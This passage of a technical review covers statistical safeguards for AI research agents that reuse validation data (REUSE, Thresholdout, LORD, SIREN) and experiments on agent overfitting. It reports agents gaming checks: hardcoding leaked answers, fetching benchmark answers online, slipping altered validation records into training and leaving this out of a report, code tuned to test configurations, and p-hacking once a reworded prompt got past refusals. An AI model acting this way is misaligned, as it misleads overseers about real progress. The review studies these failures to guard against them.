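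A more common even split counts only the comparisons that the run will make. Sun and colleagues used this rule as a baseline for runs of 200 rounds, with a threshold of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003, for every candidate. It does not cover adaptive dependence, because it leaves out the other histories the run could have had. Even so, it is stricter than REUSE in the first six rounds if no candidate has been promoted yet. With 2,000 tasks, its limit is 3.2 points in every round, while the limit for REUSE starts at 2.7.

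An improvement of three points could therefore pass REUSE in round 1 and fail the even split. Proposing it again would not help, because the even split's threshold never changes and the same two systems get the same result on the same tasks. This early advantage matters most when the best ideas come first, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. After its first promotion, REUSE is stricter than the even split, so the even split would do better in a run whose improvements come late. In live tests with 2,000 tasks, REUSE achieved much more real progress than the even split. The uneven budget may explain only part of the difference, because the agent using REUSE could also combine small gains on development data before submitting them.

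A broad class of rules that promote candidates above a threshold must require more evidence after each promotion to stay valid. Sun and colleagues prove this with an attacker that sees only promotion decisions. Each candidate it submits combines a small real improvement with a random change that has no real effect. A promotion reveals that the random change happened to suit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the attacker puts the lucky changes into one worthless candidate, much as in the majority-vote attack. This candidate passes unless the required evidence has grown at about the rate REUSE uses. The proof relies on graded scores, so it does not cover pass/fail tasks.

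### Leaks that the count does not cover

Like the guarantees for noisy answers, these guarantees fail if the agent learns about the protected data in some other way. With eight candidates, a REUSE decision has nine possible outcomes and reveals at most 3.2 bits. If the program also displayed the eight scores on 10,000 pass/fail tasks, each round could reveal up to 106 bits. After 50 rounds, the description-length bound would allow an error of more than 40 percentage points. REUSE therefore hides its certificate of total progress from the agent during the search. An engineer who reads the certificate and then rewrites the agent's instructions also leaks information that the bit count omits.

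Failure reports can reveal more than scores. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents wrote software for data on Quran recitation. In the first study, the failure reports included the correct answers, and the coding agent Codex hardcoded its solution to match them. The paper's design rules allow a report to repeat the inputs and the agent's predictions, but never the correct labels. They also require a fresh copy of the code for each run, with no earlier logs or test data on the disk, because an agent may read such files even when told not to.

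An agent with web access may find the answers online. *Glasseek* (2026) found that some agents that search the web to answer difficult questions had retrieved benchmark answers or other agents' solutions. Such leaks occurred in 11.2% of one agent's runs. Its accuracy on those runs was 91.6%, and it fell to 46.5% when the test software blocked the leaks. Blocking them alone lowered its overall score by about five points, twice the smallest gain that REUSE could detect in round 50 with 10,000 tasks.

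The evaluation set must also be independent of the data used to build the candidates. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that added 80 samples to a training set of 200 and saw validation accuracy rise from 71.67% to 75%. Eight of the added samples were altered copies of validation records, but the agent's report did not mention this. When the agent had to trace where the samples came from, it found the problem and kept the original version. Limiting feedback to one bit would not have helped, because the validation records reached the model through the training data.

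Independence can also fail between campaigns. If a second campaign starts from the winner of the first and uses the same evaluation set, its starting system already depends on that set. The guarantee then holds only if the laboratory continues the first campaign's count of rounds and promotions instead of resetting it to round 1. Agents that share an evaluation set and learn of one another's promotions also need a shared count, because the possible histories must include all their decisions.

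Memorization is the hardest leak to rule out, because the agent's language model may have seen the evaluation data during training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer two observations against it. Their agents improved over many iterations instead of starting with their best model, and fresh agents did worse when the messages they received became very short. Neither observation excludes partial memorization, which could help an agent choose among the ideas it tries. The researchers also prohibited pretrained models on tasks where the training data might overlap with the validation set, and they suggest that future work use data collected after the language model's training ended.

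## Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the experimenter generates the data and decides which effects exist, then runs a method many times and counts its false discoveries. Nobody can do this in a real research project, because the true null hypotheses are unknown. Simulations can also show whether a method works on datasets too small for its proof to apply, and how many real effects it misses.

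### Thresholdout on random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout, their noisy gatekeeper for a holdout, on data with nothing to find. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 normally distributed attributes and a label set by a coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. Every classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst follows a common recipe:

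1. Measure each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Keep the attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least one standard error from zero.
3. Take the k remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on the label.
4. Score the vote on the holdout.

In 100 runs with k = 500 and exact holdout answers, the vote's average accuracy was above 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

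The selection rule explains the size of this error. About 5% of pure-noise attributes, roughly 500 of the 10,000, pass step 2 by luck, so the vote includes nearly all that pass. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard errors in the chosen direction, enough to make a vote of 500 right on about 63% of the holdout records. Every attribute that survives step 2 happens to fit the holdout, so the step inflates the measured accuracy even though it looks like a safeguard.

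Correcting for the number of tests would not have caught the error. A Bonferroni correction for 10,001 tests requires a result at least 4.4 standard errors above 50%, and this one is about 26 above. Dwork and colleagues write in *The reusable holdout* that cross-validation and the bootstrap, which re-estimate a score on different subsets or resamples of the same records, would not have helped either.

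Dwork and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04. An attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout usually returned the training value and the analyst learned very little about the holdout. The final vote showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. However, when the vote's training and holdout accuracies were within four points, the reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to four points.

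In a companion experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a weak real relation to the label, each shifted by 0.06 standard deviations. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier without overfitting. The same set-up can be used to calculate how much accuracy an analyst could lose to false discoveries. A vote of only the 20 real attributes has a true accuracy of about 61%. With the standard holdout, a vote of 500 attributes would contain those 20 and about 480 selected by chance. It would score about 65% on the holdout, but its true accuracy would be only 52%. An analyst who trusted the holdout would choose the larger vote and lose most of the real improvement over random guessing.

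These results are encouraging for holdouts of ordinary size, but they come from a single analyst who adapts only once. The theorem also does not cover the small threshold or the Gaussian noise, so it does not guarantee that the same settings would work against a different analyst.

### Two thousand hypotheses in a stream

Sargsyan simulated the overnight campaign of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of which were real effects. P-values for the true nulls were uniform, and those for real effects came from a distribution concentrated near zero. Over 100 runs, a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 40.9% and found 64% of the real effects. LORD, which adjusts each threshold according to past discoveries, had a false discovery rate of 1.1% against a target of 5%, but found only 29% of the real effects.

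The table converts these averages into approximate counts for one campaign. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg rows are calculations from the same assumptions, not simulation results.

| Rule | Real effects found, of 200 | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| LORD | 58 | Fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | Fewer than 1 | 0.1% |
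| Benjamini–Hochberg | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |

LORD removed nearly all of the 90 false discoveries but also lost 70 real ones. Benjamini–Hochberg, which requires all the p-values at once, would have kept 21 of those 70. An agent that needs each decision immediately therefore gives up some power that a laboratory could recover by reanalysing all the p-values at the end.

About one in eight of the real effects in this simulation had a p-value below one in a million, and LORD depends on such discoveries to refill its budget. An agent that improves a well-tuned model would rarely find an effect that strong. If two models disagree on 10% of a 10,000-record holdout, a true gain of half a percentage point is 1.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. LORD would probably find far fewer than 29% of such gains.

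Sargsyan's simulation drew the p-values directly from their distributions, so it tested LORD's accounting but not the statistical test that produces the p-values. Sargsyan also ran the complete system on an artificial classification problem with 6,000 points, where three of the five proposed changes were real improvements and two made no difference. With about 720 separate records for each test, the system found all three improvements and rejected the other two changes. The improvements were large because the baseline could draw only a straight boundary on a problem that needed a curved one.

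### Repeated replacement of a system

Guo simulated a search in which each adopted candidate becomes the starting point for the next. The simulated system has two settings. Increasing one improves performance everywhere, while increasing the other raises the score in a development environment and lowers it in an audit environment. In each of 20 rounds, the search tries 16 random changes to the current system on a few cases and submits one for a decision. An adoption is false unless the candidate is better by more than 0.01 in both environments.

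The table gives averages over 5,000 runs. Guo's procedure, Evidence-Gated Research, requires strong evidence from both environments before adopting a candidate. The staged version opens the second environment only after a candidate passes the first, and the flexible version also moves the observations saved in one environment to the next. Guo compares both versions with a baseline that uses the same kind of test but always collects the full sample in each environment.

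| Rule for adoption | False share of adoptions | Good candidates adopted | Final audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average in development | 62.4% | 90.7% | 0.493 |
| e-LOND on development evidence | 62.1% | 46.1% | 0.489 |
| Higher average in both environments | 3.4% | 86.7% | 0.705 |
| Baseline: full sample in both environments, with e-LOND | 0% | 18.8% | 0.641 |
| Evidence-Gated Research, staged | 0% | 19.6% | 0.642 |
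| Evidence-Gated Research, flexible | 0% | 25.1% | 0.657 |

When the search used only development evidence, the e-LOND correction halved the power and left the share of approvals that were false almost unchanged. The candidates really were better in development, so e-LOND correctly approved them on that evidence, but this did not establish that they were better in the audit. Guo's formulas give the starting system an audit score of about 0.55, so both development-only rules made the system worse.

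Evidence-Gated Research made no false adoptions in the 5,000 runs, so the probability of one in any given run is below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. But it rejected between 75% and 80% of the good candidates. Simply comparing averages in both environments produced the best final system, despite some false adoptions. In a short search with plenty of good candidates, missing them can do more harm than an occasional false adoption. Most of the protection in this simulation came from checking the audit environment at all, and the stricter statistical threshold added much less.

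The threshold matters more in a long search with few good ideas. Guo simulated streams in which no candidate was good enough to adopt, and applied a two-environment test that was valid for each candidate but did not correct for the number of candidates. By 500 steps, 99.9% of the streams contained at least one false adoption. If the steps are independent, an error rate of 1.4% per step is enough to produce this result.

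Guo also compared the staged version with testing both environments in full, on 600 comparisons among 25 small neural networks. The staged version adopted the same good candidates and used 56% fewer observations.

### Evidence counted more than once

In Guo's test of reused evidence, choosing among 64 variants with the same data used for the decision gave a false-result rate of 3.8%. With 1, 4 and 16 variants, reuse gave rates of 0.063%, 0.223% and 0.988%. The rate grows almost in proportion to the number of variants because each one adds another independent chance of a lucky result. Correcting for the number of variants is therefore enough here, but not in Dwork and colleagues' experiment, where the analyst combines hundreds of lucky attributes instead of selecting one.

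Related records cause a different kind of double counting. Guo simulated clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patient, with a correlation of 0.95 within each cluster. When the test treated every row as new evidence, candidates with no real advantage passed in 72.8% of trials. When it combined each cluster into one observation, the rate fell to 1.27%.

A betting e-value shows why the error is so large. Suppose a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and all ten measurements of one patient favour the new model, which would happen by chance half the time. Counting the patient as one observation raises the stake from 1 to 1.5, but counting each measurement as a separate observation raises it to about 58, well past the threshold of 20 for a discovery in a single test.

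The overlapping splits of cross-validation create the same problem. In 4,000 trials with no real difference between two models, Sargsyan found that an ordinary t-test on cross-validation scores gave a false positive 37% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. A permutation test on separate records did so 4.9% of the time.

### Power of the e-value rules

Guo compared several online rules on identical streams of 500 e-values, with real effects in 5% of the tests. The column of real effects found is based on the average of 25 real effects per stream.

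| Rule | Power | Real effects found, of 25 | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wise rule | 41.5% | 10 | 0.020% |
| e-LOND | 61.9% | 15 | 0.015% |
| e-LORD | 89.0% | 22 | 0.055% |
| e-SAFFRON | 88.8% | 22 | 0.055% |

Every rule kept the false discovery rate below 0.1%, so e-LORD and e-SAFFRON found seven more real effects than e-LOND with almost no increase in errors. There was no advantage to e-SAFFRON over e-LORD because it saves budget when many effects are real, and only 5% were real in this stream.

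Much of e-LOND's disadvantage probably comes from how Guo spread its error budget over time. The formula assigns about 65% of the budget to the first test and 92% to the first ten, leaving 8% for the other 490. Discoveries make later thresholds more lenient, but detecting a real effect late in the stream still requires very strong evidence. A flatter schedule would probably narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues show that e-LOND can match e-LORD exactly if it uses the same sequence of budget fractions. They also recommend setting e-LORD's initial fraction according to the total number of tests, a number that a laboratory may not know when an agent starts work.

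Zhang and colleagues ran their own simulation with 500 correlated tests, real effects of three standard errors and a target false discovery rate of 5%. E-LORD and e-SAFFRON again had much higher power than e-LOND. The p-value version of SAFFRON greatly exceeded the target, but LORD++ stayed within it, even though no theorem guarantees this under such complex dependence.

They also applied the e-value rules to seven months of New York taxi records, where five known events, including a marathon and a snowstorm, allow a partial check of the results. With a target of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 time points, of which 8.5% fell outside the known events, while e-LOND flagged 33, with 6.1% outside. Some of those outside points could be real anomalies that nobody had labelled, so false discoveries are harder to count in real data than in simulations.

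### Choices the experimenter makes

The share of discoveries that are false depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which the experimenter sets in a simulation. Sargsyan's fixed threshold produced 41% false discoveries when 10% of the hypotheses were true. Under the same assumptions, it would produce about 89% if 1% were true and 7% if half were true. Nobody knows in advance what share of a research agent's hypotheses are true.

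The search policy also affects power. In another of Guo's studies, small neural networks classified handwritten digits under three kinds of conditions, and the search proposed either small changes to the current network or candidates from the whole range of options. With the same networks and adoption rule, searching the whole range raised power from about 32% to 70%. Power measured with one kind of search may therefore be a poor predictor of power with another, although the guarantee against false adoptions applies to both.

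Simulated data are also simpler than most real data. Dwork and colleagues' records are independent by construction, and Guo's reuse test gives every variant separate evidence. In a laboratory, candidates usually share a validation set and are often small edits of one another, so their errors are related in ways these simulations leave out.

None of the simulated analysts is a language model. Dwork and colleagues' analyst follows a four-step procedure, and Sargsyan's hypotheses do not depend on earlier results. Guo's search makes random changes or picks from a fixed list, and Guo describes tests with language models and fully agentic searches as important future work. A language-model agent can read an error message, guess what the test contains and write code for that case, whereas these simulated analysts can respond only to the numbers their rules use.

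## Experiments with agents that improve models against a reused validation set

In three experiments from 2026, researchers let language-model agents consult the same validation data many times and held out other data to check the results. Bertran and colleagues found very little overfitting in the models their agents produced. Sun and colleagues found that up to a fifth of the changes an agent adopted were not improvements. Gallego found that 30% of the programs that agents had made faster lost that speedup on a new configuration. These results are compatible because the first concerns the quality of the final model, the second whether each change adopted along the way was an improvement, and the third whether the agent's code works outside the test conditions.

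### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues wanted to know why reused benchmarks do less harm than worst-case theory allows. They suspected that successful strategies are simple. A model that scores well only because it suits 5,000 particular records should be hard to describe briefly, whereas a good recipe for training a model often takes a few words. Their experiment divides the work among three agents, each a Claude Opus model running in Claude Code:

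1. The explorer edits a training script, trains a model, reads its validation score and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new best score, the compressor reads its logs and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Other agents can check the description for gaps in up to four rounds.
3. The reproducer receives only this description and the training data. It builds a model, which the experimenters' software then scores on the validation set.

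The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying photographs, generating images and modelling language. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and each task had a separate holdout of the same size. The explorer could request scores but not open the validation files.

On all eight tasks, the explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout the run. For 38 of the explorers' 41 new best scores, a reproducer given a 32-token description came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. A 64-token description gave the same count. All three failures were on photograph tasks, where the description left out too much detail.

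A finer test on language modelling shows that very little information can be enough to reproduce a strategy's performance. The explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Five reproducers matched its holdout performance from 16 tokens of dense shorthand. They did clearly worse with 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two details of the network.

The 5% margin is generous, however. On the film reviews, reproducers with an empty description reached about 91% accuracy, while the best model in a later set of runs reached about 94%. The relative difference is under 4%, so a reproducer given no information about the strategy could have passed. The same is true of the census task. The margin is harder to meet on the synthetic gene-expression task, where an empty description gave about 62% and the best model about 75%. The close match between validation and holdout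 scores is therefore better evidence against overfitting than the count of 38.

### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues next repeated the search with their one-bit ladder in place of validation scores. They ran both versions three times on each of the eight tasks. On every task, the one-bit explorer matched the score-based explorer on the holdout or did slightly better.

They infer that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough that yes-or-no feedback is sufficient. A long search for half-point gains might depend more on exact scores, and three runs per task were too few to rule out a small loss in performance.

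The ladder also provides a margin of error for each result. The table shows the final best model on the five classification tasks, for runs limited to 50 queries and seven improvements.

| Task | Validation examples | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
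| ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points and were always within the margins. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap much above one point for a final model on any of these tasks, so the largest gap could include some real overfitting. The margins were narrow enough to show that the best models beat the early ones.

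### Agents told to maximize the score at all costs

To test whether short descriptions would expose overfitting, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause it. They told the explorer that its only objective was to maximize the validation score and let it read the validation examples. On five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images. Two of those five sets contained deliberately wrong labels.

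The agents responded by training on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned a finished model on them, some mixed them into the training data, and some switched to training only on them. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

Fresh reproducers that had 128-token descriptions but no validation examples could not recover these gains. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

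These agents were training on the answers, which is much easier to detect than the slow overfitting that comes from reading many scores. A model that had gained one point by luck would pass the check. The experiment changed both the instructions and the access to examples at once, so it cannot separate their effects, although none of the agents' methods would have worked without that access. The check could still help a laboratory that suspects an agent of training on its validation data, because it requires no fresh data, only another agent and another training run.

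### Two hundred rounds of self-improvement

Sun and colleagues examined every change that an agent adopted. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to improve a program that predicts forest type from data such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight configurations, each differing from its starting point in at most two settings. A promotion rule determined whether any of them replaced the current version, using a fixed evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Sun and colleagues repeated the run with 30 random seeds for each evaluation set size and measured the true effect of each promotion on 50,000 other examples.

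The researchers compared eight promotion rules, and the table shows five of them. "Best of eight" promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain, however small. "Elite" promotes the same way but lets the agent build on any of the four best configurations so far. The next rule requires a p-value below 0.05, and the one after it splits that error budget evenly over the whole run, requiring a p-value below 0.05/1,600. REUSE, their own method, adjusts its threshold to cover every history of decisions the agent might have seen. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the starting program.

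| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 71 (17%) | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 59 (14%) | 6.85 |
| p below 0.05 | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 3 (1%) | 7.23 |
| Even split | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The other three rules also promoted any candidate with a higher score. With 2,000 examples, between 17% and 20% of their promotions were false, and all 30 runs under "best of eight" included at least one false promotion.

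An ordinary significance test removed most of these errors without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.05, 1,600 comparisons could have produced about 80 false promotions in a single run, but only four of the 30 runs had any. Most proposals were probably worse than the current version, so they had little chance of passing. A repeated proposal also gets the same result on the same examples, so there were well under 1,600 separate chances for error.

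REUSE made no false promotions in 30 runs, but that result is compatible with an error in up to about 10% of runs. The support for its 5% limit therefore comes mainly from the theorem. Sun and colleagues also tried 11 ways of dividing the error budget, with ten seeds each, and none of the 317 promotions was false.

With 2,000 examples, REUSE gained three times as much as the even split, but its uneven error budget probably explains little of this. Sun and colleagues also ran a test that submitted one candidate to the evaluation set in every round, without letting the agent first combine small gains on 20,000 development examples. In that test, REUSE made 30 promotions in 30 runs, fewer than the 38 under the even split.

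REUSE's average of 7.02 also depends heavily on four runs that gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points. No run under any other rule gained more than 7.5 points with 2,000 examples. Without those four runs, the average would be about 6.5, so "best of eight" did slightly better in a typical run. With 10,000 examples, REUSE and "best of eight" had equal averages.

### What counted as a false promotion

Sun and colleagues called a promotion false if the new version did no better than the old one on the 50,000 held-out examples. Many of the changes had such tiny effects that this test could misclassify them. If two versions disagree on 5% of cases, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.1 points. A change that improves performance by 0.05 points would then count as false about 31% of the time, and a change with no effect would count as an improvement about half the time.

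The 20.7% figure could therefore be too high or too low, because some promotions counted as false were probably small improvements and some counted as improvements were probably worthless. Other promotions clearly did harm. The worst under the elite rule lost 1.12 points and the worst under "best of eight" lost 0.89, both far more than measurement error could explain.

The zero for REUSE is more secure because, with 2,000 examples, its smallest promotion gained 1.20 points on the held-out set, and with 10,000 examples the smallest gained 0.34.

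The share of false promotions would probably differ in another project. Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a stronger model might propose more real improvements. The agent could choose only from a menu of eleven settings on one dataset, so it could not write code that exploited the evaluation set. Many runs ended with similar gains of a little over seven points, which suggests that they had nearly exhausted the menu. If so, a longer run would tend to have a higher share of false promotions.

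### A sound final model and a sound record of claims

Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting because they compared validation and holdout scores for the same model. By that measure, Sun and colleagues also found little. Under "best of eight" with 2,000 examples, the agent saw exact scores throughout, but the evaluation set overstated the final gain by an average of only 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement was 0.15 points.

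The false promotions did little damage to the final model because the losses they caused were small compared with the real gains. A run under "best of eight" made 13 promotions on average, and two or three of them were false. Each false promotion lost less than a point, while the run as a whole gained seven points.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues separates the two effects more directly. They weakened the screening on development data, so that poor candidates were more likely to reach the evaluation set, and ran REUSE with and without its final test. With the test, the agent adopted 47 changes, all real improvements, and rejected all nine candidates that were not. In ten runs without the test, it adopted six changes that were not improvements. The final models were about equally good.

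Bertran and colleagues did not check whether each new best model was truly better than the previous one, so some of their improvements could be false too. But their agents set only 41 new bests across eight tasks, and if the typical improvement was large, fewer of them would be false than in Sun and colleagues' runs.

The amount of protection an agent needs therefore depends on how people will use its output. If a company only wants to use the final model, it can let the agent search freely and then measure that model once on fresh data. An engineer who reads the log to learn which changes work needs every entry to be reliable. At a false share of 20%, one lesson in five would be wrong, and a later agent that reads the same log could build on those errors. A scientific paper that credits a result to ten separate improvements has the same problem.

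Even a sound record may not show which changes helped, because a single promotion under REUSE can combine several changes that the agent accumulated on development data. The guarantee covers the combination, and some of the changes in it may do nothing.

### Correcting the score of the best candidate

A good final model can still come with an inflated score if the agent reports the highest of many results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN for searches that try many prompts or program settings. It works after the search has ended:

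1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a set of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split the questions in half at random. Score the candidates on one half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Score the weighted mixture on the other half.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

SIREN calculates a margin of error by randomly reweighting the questions, without repeating the search. The calculation accounts for the questions' effect on both the weights and the final score.

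The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. For each combination of subject and search method, they compared the average reported score with a reference value computed from many random splits. Reporting the highest score gave averages 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it.

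Much of that gap comes from the choice of reference, which uses the same weighting as SIREN. The weights are nearly equal, so two candidates that score 25% and 30% receive weights of about 49% and 51%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best candidate may truly be better than that. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can reflect the reporting rule as well as error.

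Another baseline gives a better estimate of the inflation due to chance. It picks the single best candidate on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The highest score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this baseline in all four combinations, which is close to the size of many improvements that research agents report.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. In one test, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. Tuning appeared to help, since the best tuned prompt scored 21.4% and the baseline that chooses and scores on different halves gave 21.1%. SIREN gave 19.3%, which suggests that tuning did not help. The split-half figure is better suited to someone who plans to use only the best prompt, but SIREN's margins of error remain reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals meant to cover the true value 95%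 of the time did so in as few as 89.8% of cases when the method picked a single winner, and in at least 93.7% with SIREN's weights.

### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Agents that build complete solutions to machine-learning problems seem to lose more from choosing by validation score. MLE-bench tests them on 75 past contests from the website Kaggle and records how often they would have won a medal. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing an agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. A real contestant could not choose by test score.

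Overfitting may explain only part of this gap of 9 to 13 points. The gap is the advantage of choosing by test score, which an agent cannot do in practice. The highest of many test scores is partly luck, even if the agent has never reused its validation data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues name several other causes. In earlier systems, agents calculated and reported their own validation scores, so a bug or a flattering choice of method could inflate them. The agents also split the data at random, so a solution could win because its validation set was easier. To remove these problems, the researchers split the labelled data once for all candidates. The agent trains on 80% of it, separate software scores each candidate on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission.

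On a set of 30 contests, the agent's average position on the Kaggle leaderboard rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72 hours. If the agent had been overfitting heavily, the extra search should have made its results worse. The researchers conclude from experiments that removed one component at a time that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorized the validation data.

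*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that the gap was a particular problem for search methods that share less information between attempts. It hypothesizes that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates rather than the number of submissions, because an agent would tend to choose the solution with the most lenient validation method. The paper did not test this, but if the hypothesis is right, a fixed hidden split would help more than correcting for the number of attempts.

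### Programs specialized to the test

Chance matters much less in Gallego's experiment with programs for graphics processors. The experiment covered 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, and each run lasted 10 to 15 rounds. A program counted as a win if it became at least 5% faster on the configurations, such as problem sizes, that the search measured. Of 53 wins, 16 gave wrong answers or gained less than 5% on the final test, which used a configuration the search had never measured.

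| Cause of failure | Programs | Example | Speed in the search | Speed on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | Fourier transform with a fast path for one size | 2.95 times | 0.23 times |
| Wrong in cases the search never ran | 2 | Cryptographic program with an incorrect constant | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| Suited only to the pattern of the measured data | 3 | Sorting method for evenly spread values | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
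| Hardware already at its limit | 2 | Wave simulation | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

Speeds are relative to the starting program.

Lucky measurements explain few, if any, of the other failures. Gallego timed each program repeatedly, and scores on tasks limited by computing speed varied by less than 1%. Rerunning the Fourier program at the measured size would have confirmed that it was nearly three times as fast. More test data of the same kind, added noise or a stricter significance threshold would therefore not have eliminated most of these failures. Searching the code for branches that depend on particular configuration values would have exposed some of them, but the rest showed up only when the programs ran under different conditions.

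Some of the specialized code was hard to spot. Opus 4.7 doubled the speed of one cryptographic program by rewriting a shared routine, and nothing in the code referred to a particular configuration. But on the final test, the program used that routine more heavily, ran short of fast memory and slowed to a third of its original speed.

Classifying the causes involves some judgement. An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, assigned them, citing specific code and measurements, and the experimenters reviewed its decisions. A second AI auditor that could not see the first one's grades agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases. They agreed on 18 when they only had to separate harmless failures from the rest.

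The 30% failure rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 53 wins, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. The experiment used one type of chip and one run per pairing of model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the runs with Opus 4.7, one program again lost about 11% of its starting speed on the final test, but because of different code. Another of the original wins did not recur.

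Instructions gave little protection. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for one measured value without breaking a rule against hard-coding configuration values, because the program read the value at run time.

Keeping the final test secret helped more, because a leak could make a specialized program look general. On one of the tasks whose description disclosed the final configuration, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on the final test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the run, the new program ran 0.68 times as fast as the original.

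## Experiments with agents that analyse data and report conclusions

When an agent reports what a survey shows about immigration or coffee, nobody can score its claim on a holdout, because the true effect is unknown. The usual check is a p-value, which is reliable only if the agent would have run the same analysis even if the data had been different. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents often chose their analysis after seeing results, and reviewers could seldom tell this from the finished report.

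### Agents asked for a finding

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, gave two coding agents the data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight prompts, which varied in how they framed the question and how hard they pushed for a significant result, and ran 640 sessions. Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones. Both agents refused explicit requests to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

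Both agents stopped refusing when a reworded prompt presented the search as a responsible way to report uncertainty and asked for an upper bound on the effect. They then tried many specifications (complete sets of analytic choices) and reported large estimates. The estimates shifted most in observational studies, which leave an analyst many defensible choices, and less in randomized experiments.

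Newer agents do the same under a milder request. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a result with p at or below 0.05 in 54% of runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. An analyst who ran independent tests on pure noise and reported the smallest p-value would need about 15 tests to get p at or below 0.05 in 54% of attempts, and about 76 to get it in 98%.

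At error rates this high, false findings would far outnumber true ones. In Colquhoun's example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, a false-positive rate of 54% would produce 486 false findings and at most 100 true ones. However, the prompt asked for a finding, and an agent with a narrower question would have fewer analyses to try.

### Opposite conclusions from one dataset

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, never asked for a particular result. They gave agents a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents, running Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, studied four disputed questions:

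- whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media harms adolescents' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 specifications to report. For each question, twenty agents worked under each belief.

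On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. For a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which analytic choices alone must have produced.

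The agents also exaggerated the strength of the evidence. The average Z statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) differed between the two camps by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams.

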